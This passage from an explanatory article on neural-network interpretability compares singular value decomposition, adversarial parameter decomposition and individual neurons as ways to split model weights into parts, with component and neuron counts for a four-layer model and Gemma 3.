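| 3 | 4,608 | 3,472 | 92 |
| All | 18,432 | 9,972 | 205 |

The method had 38,912 components available, more than twice the number of singular values, but used only about a quarter of them. So in this model the parts do not outnumber the singular values in any layer as a whole, though they might in a single matrix. SVD's requirement that components be perpendicular is a bigger problem here than its limit on their number, though the objection to that limit is correct in principle.

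The query matrix of layer 1 has 768 rows and 768 columns but uses only 15 components. Their sum has rank at most 15, so it has at most $15 \times (1{,}536 - 15) = 22{,}815$ free parameters, about 4% of the number of entries in the matrix.

However, these counts describe a slightly worse model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components with some importance at each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary's search also produced a divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of "unimportant" components matter a great deal.

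Full resistance to the adversary may be too strict a requirement for a network with superposition. Suppose 50 inactive features each add interference of +0.01 and another 50 each add −0.01. The total is zero, but an adversary who deletes the negative half raises it to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled on a rule for how much resistance to require.

The number of components in use stayed steady when the number available changed. Four further runs had between half and four times as many components available as the original run, and in each, 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, transcoders, which use many rarely active units to imitate MLP layers, used nearly all the units they had. The count still depends on the definition of "in use" and on the weights $\beta_1$ to $\beta_5$.

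Some components also span several attention heads. One query component and one key component, each important at more than 96% of tokens, together make several heads in layer 1 attend to recent tokens. An SVD of each head's query–key product would divide this behaviour among the heads.

### Neurons as the parts

An MLP's neurons, the entries of the long vector between its two projections, are a simpler candidate for its parts. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one by one because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the standard explanation for such neurons.

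In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the original example of superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread over several dog neurons, but now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the classifier behind much of the early work, had been easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the network's design and the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

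Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. The figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Two Anthropic researchers reached a compatible result by examining what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both where the text should name John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and where it should name the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has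 a simple description even though its inputs seem unrelated.

This result does not rule out superposition. The layer in the three-feature example also depends on its features rarely occurring together. But the result does suggest that neurons are more useful units than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests this, because it found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do.

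If neurons are the right units, an SVD of an MLP matrix discards important information, because it ignores which directions are neurons. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons have incoming and outgoing matrices that are both the identity, so the input $(0, 1)$ gives the output $(0, 1)$. Rotating the incoming matrix's outputs by 45 degrees anticlockwise, and building the reverse rotation into the outgoing matrix, changes the neurons but leaves all the singular values at 1. Without the ReLU, the network would still compute the same function. With the ReLU, the input $(0, 1)$ now gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

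Clean neurons would also make the limit on the number of singular components matter more. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed column of the down-projection to the token's vector, so the down-projection is a sum of rank-one components, one per neuron. In the four-layer model, each MLP has 3,072 neurons that write into 768 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, their output directions couldn't all be perpendicular, and an SVD could return at most 768 components, a quarter of the number of neurons.

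Attention has no such neurons. A head's value and output matrices act only through their product, so rotating the space between them doesn't change the head's output. An SVD of the product therefore leaves out nothing important inside the head. Goodfire's Dan Balsam, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, expects parameter decomposition to be most useful for attention, because MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable.

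### Parts used on one input and over all inputs

Part of the dispute over effective parameters comes from confusing the number a network needs across all inputs with the number it needs for a typical input. A component needed for only one word in a million counts toward the first number but not the second. A model can need nearly all its parameters for its whole training text but only a small fraction of them for any one token.

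The three-feature matrix shows that a split with more components in total can need fewer of them for a given input. The matrix's SVD has two components, and most inputs need both. Splitting it by feature gives three components, but an input with one feature needs only one. The adversarial method similarly allows many components as long as each token needs few. An average token needs 205 components, which take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers to write down, or 1–3% of the 28 million in the decomposed matrices.

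For neurons, the count per token is much higher. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations at each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. But they did not zero any activations in a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule, according to inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

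inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models alongside the other counts. The total numbers of neurons follow from the shares that the models kept, 37.9% and 21.5%.

| Network | Parts counted | Total | Needed for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features in a plane | Singular components | 2 | Usually 2 |
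| Three features in a plane | One component per feature | 3 | 1 |
| Four-layer language model | Components in use | 9,972 | 205 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | MLP neurons | about 37,000 | about 14,000 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | MLP neurons | about 1.3 million | about 286,000 |

The larger Gemma model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smaller one, but about twenty times as many neurons in total. Calling a large model "sparser" is therefore accurate only if it refers to the share. The rows for different kinds of parts are not directly comparable, because the tests allowed different amounts of damage.

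Even for one input, the count depends on the test. To predict the closing bracket after "< u , v", the four-layer model needed 14 components when all the others were absent. Those 14 failed completely when the adversary could switch the others on and off. For a shorter version of the prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 162 components under this stricter test.

A weight matrix is the same for every input, so its singular values should be compared with the number of components used across all inputs. The matrix can have a high effective rank even if only a few components are active on each token. Because a component may be active on few tokens, a removal experiment on a limited sample of text can miss components that the model uses. If deleting a component raises the loss by 2 on one token in 100,000 and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.00002.

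### The case for SVD

The SVD is still far easier to compute than the alternatives. A laptop can decompose the 24 matrices of the four-layer model in seconds. The adversarial method requires first training an importance network, which by its stated dimensions has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

An SVD also gives the same answer each time, apart from signs and ties, so researchers can agree on the singular values even when they interpret them differently. Its components add up exactly to the original matrix. Parameter decomposition starts from random values, and its result depends on how the researcher weights its five losses.

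The third advantage is that an SVD needs no data. A learned decomposition can find only the parts that its sample of text activates. If a model responds in a special way to a phrase missing from the sample, the weights responsible may end up in $\Delta$ or among the components that look unused. The SVD still includes those weights, although it may spread them over many components and doesn't show what they do.
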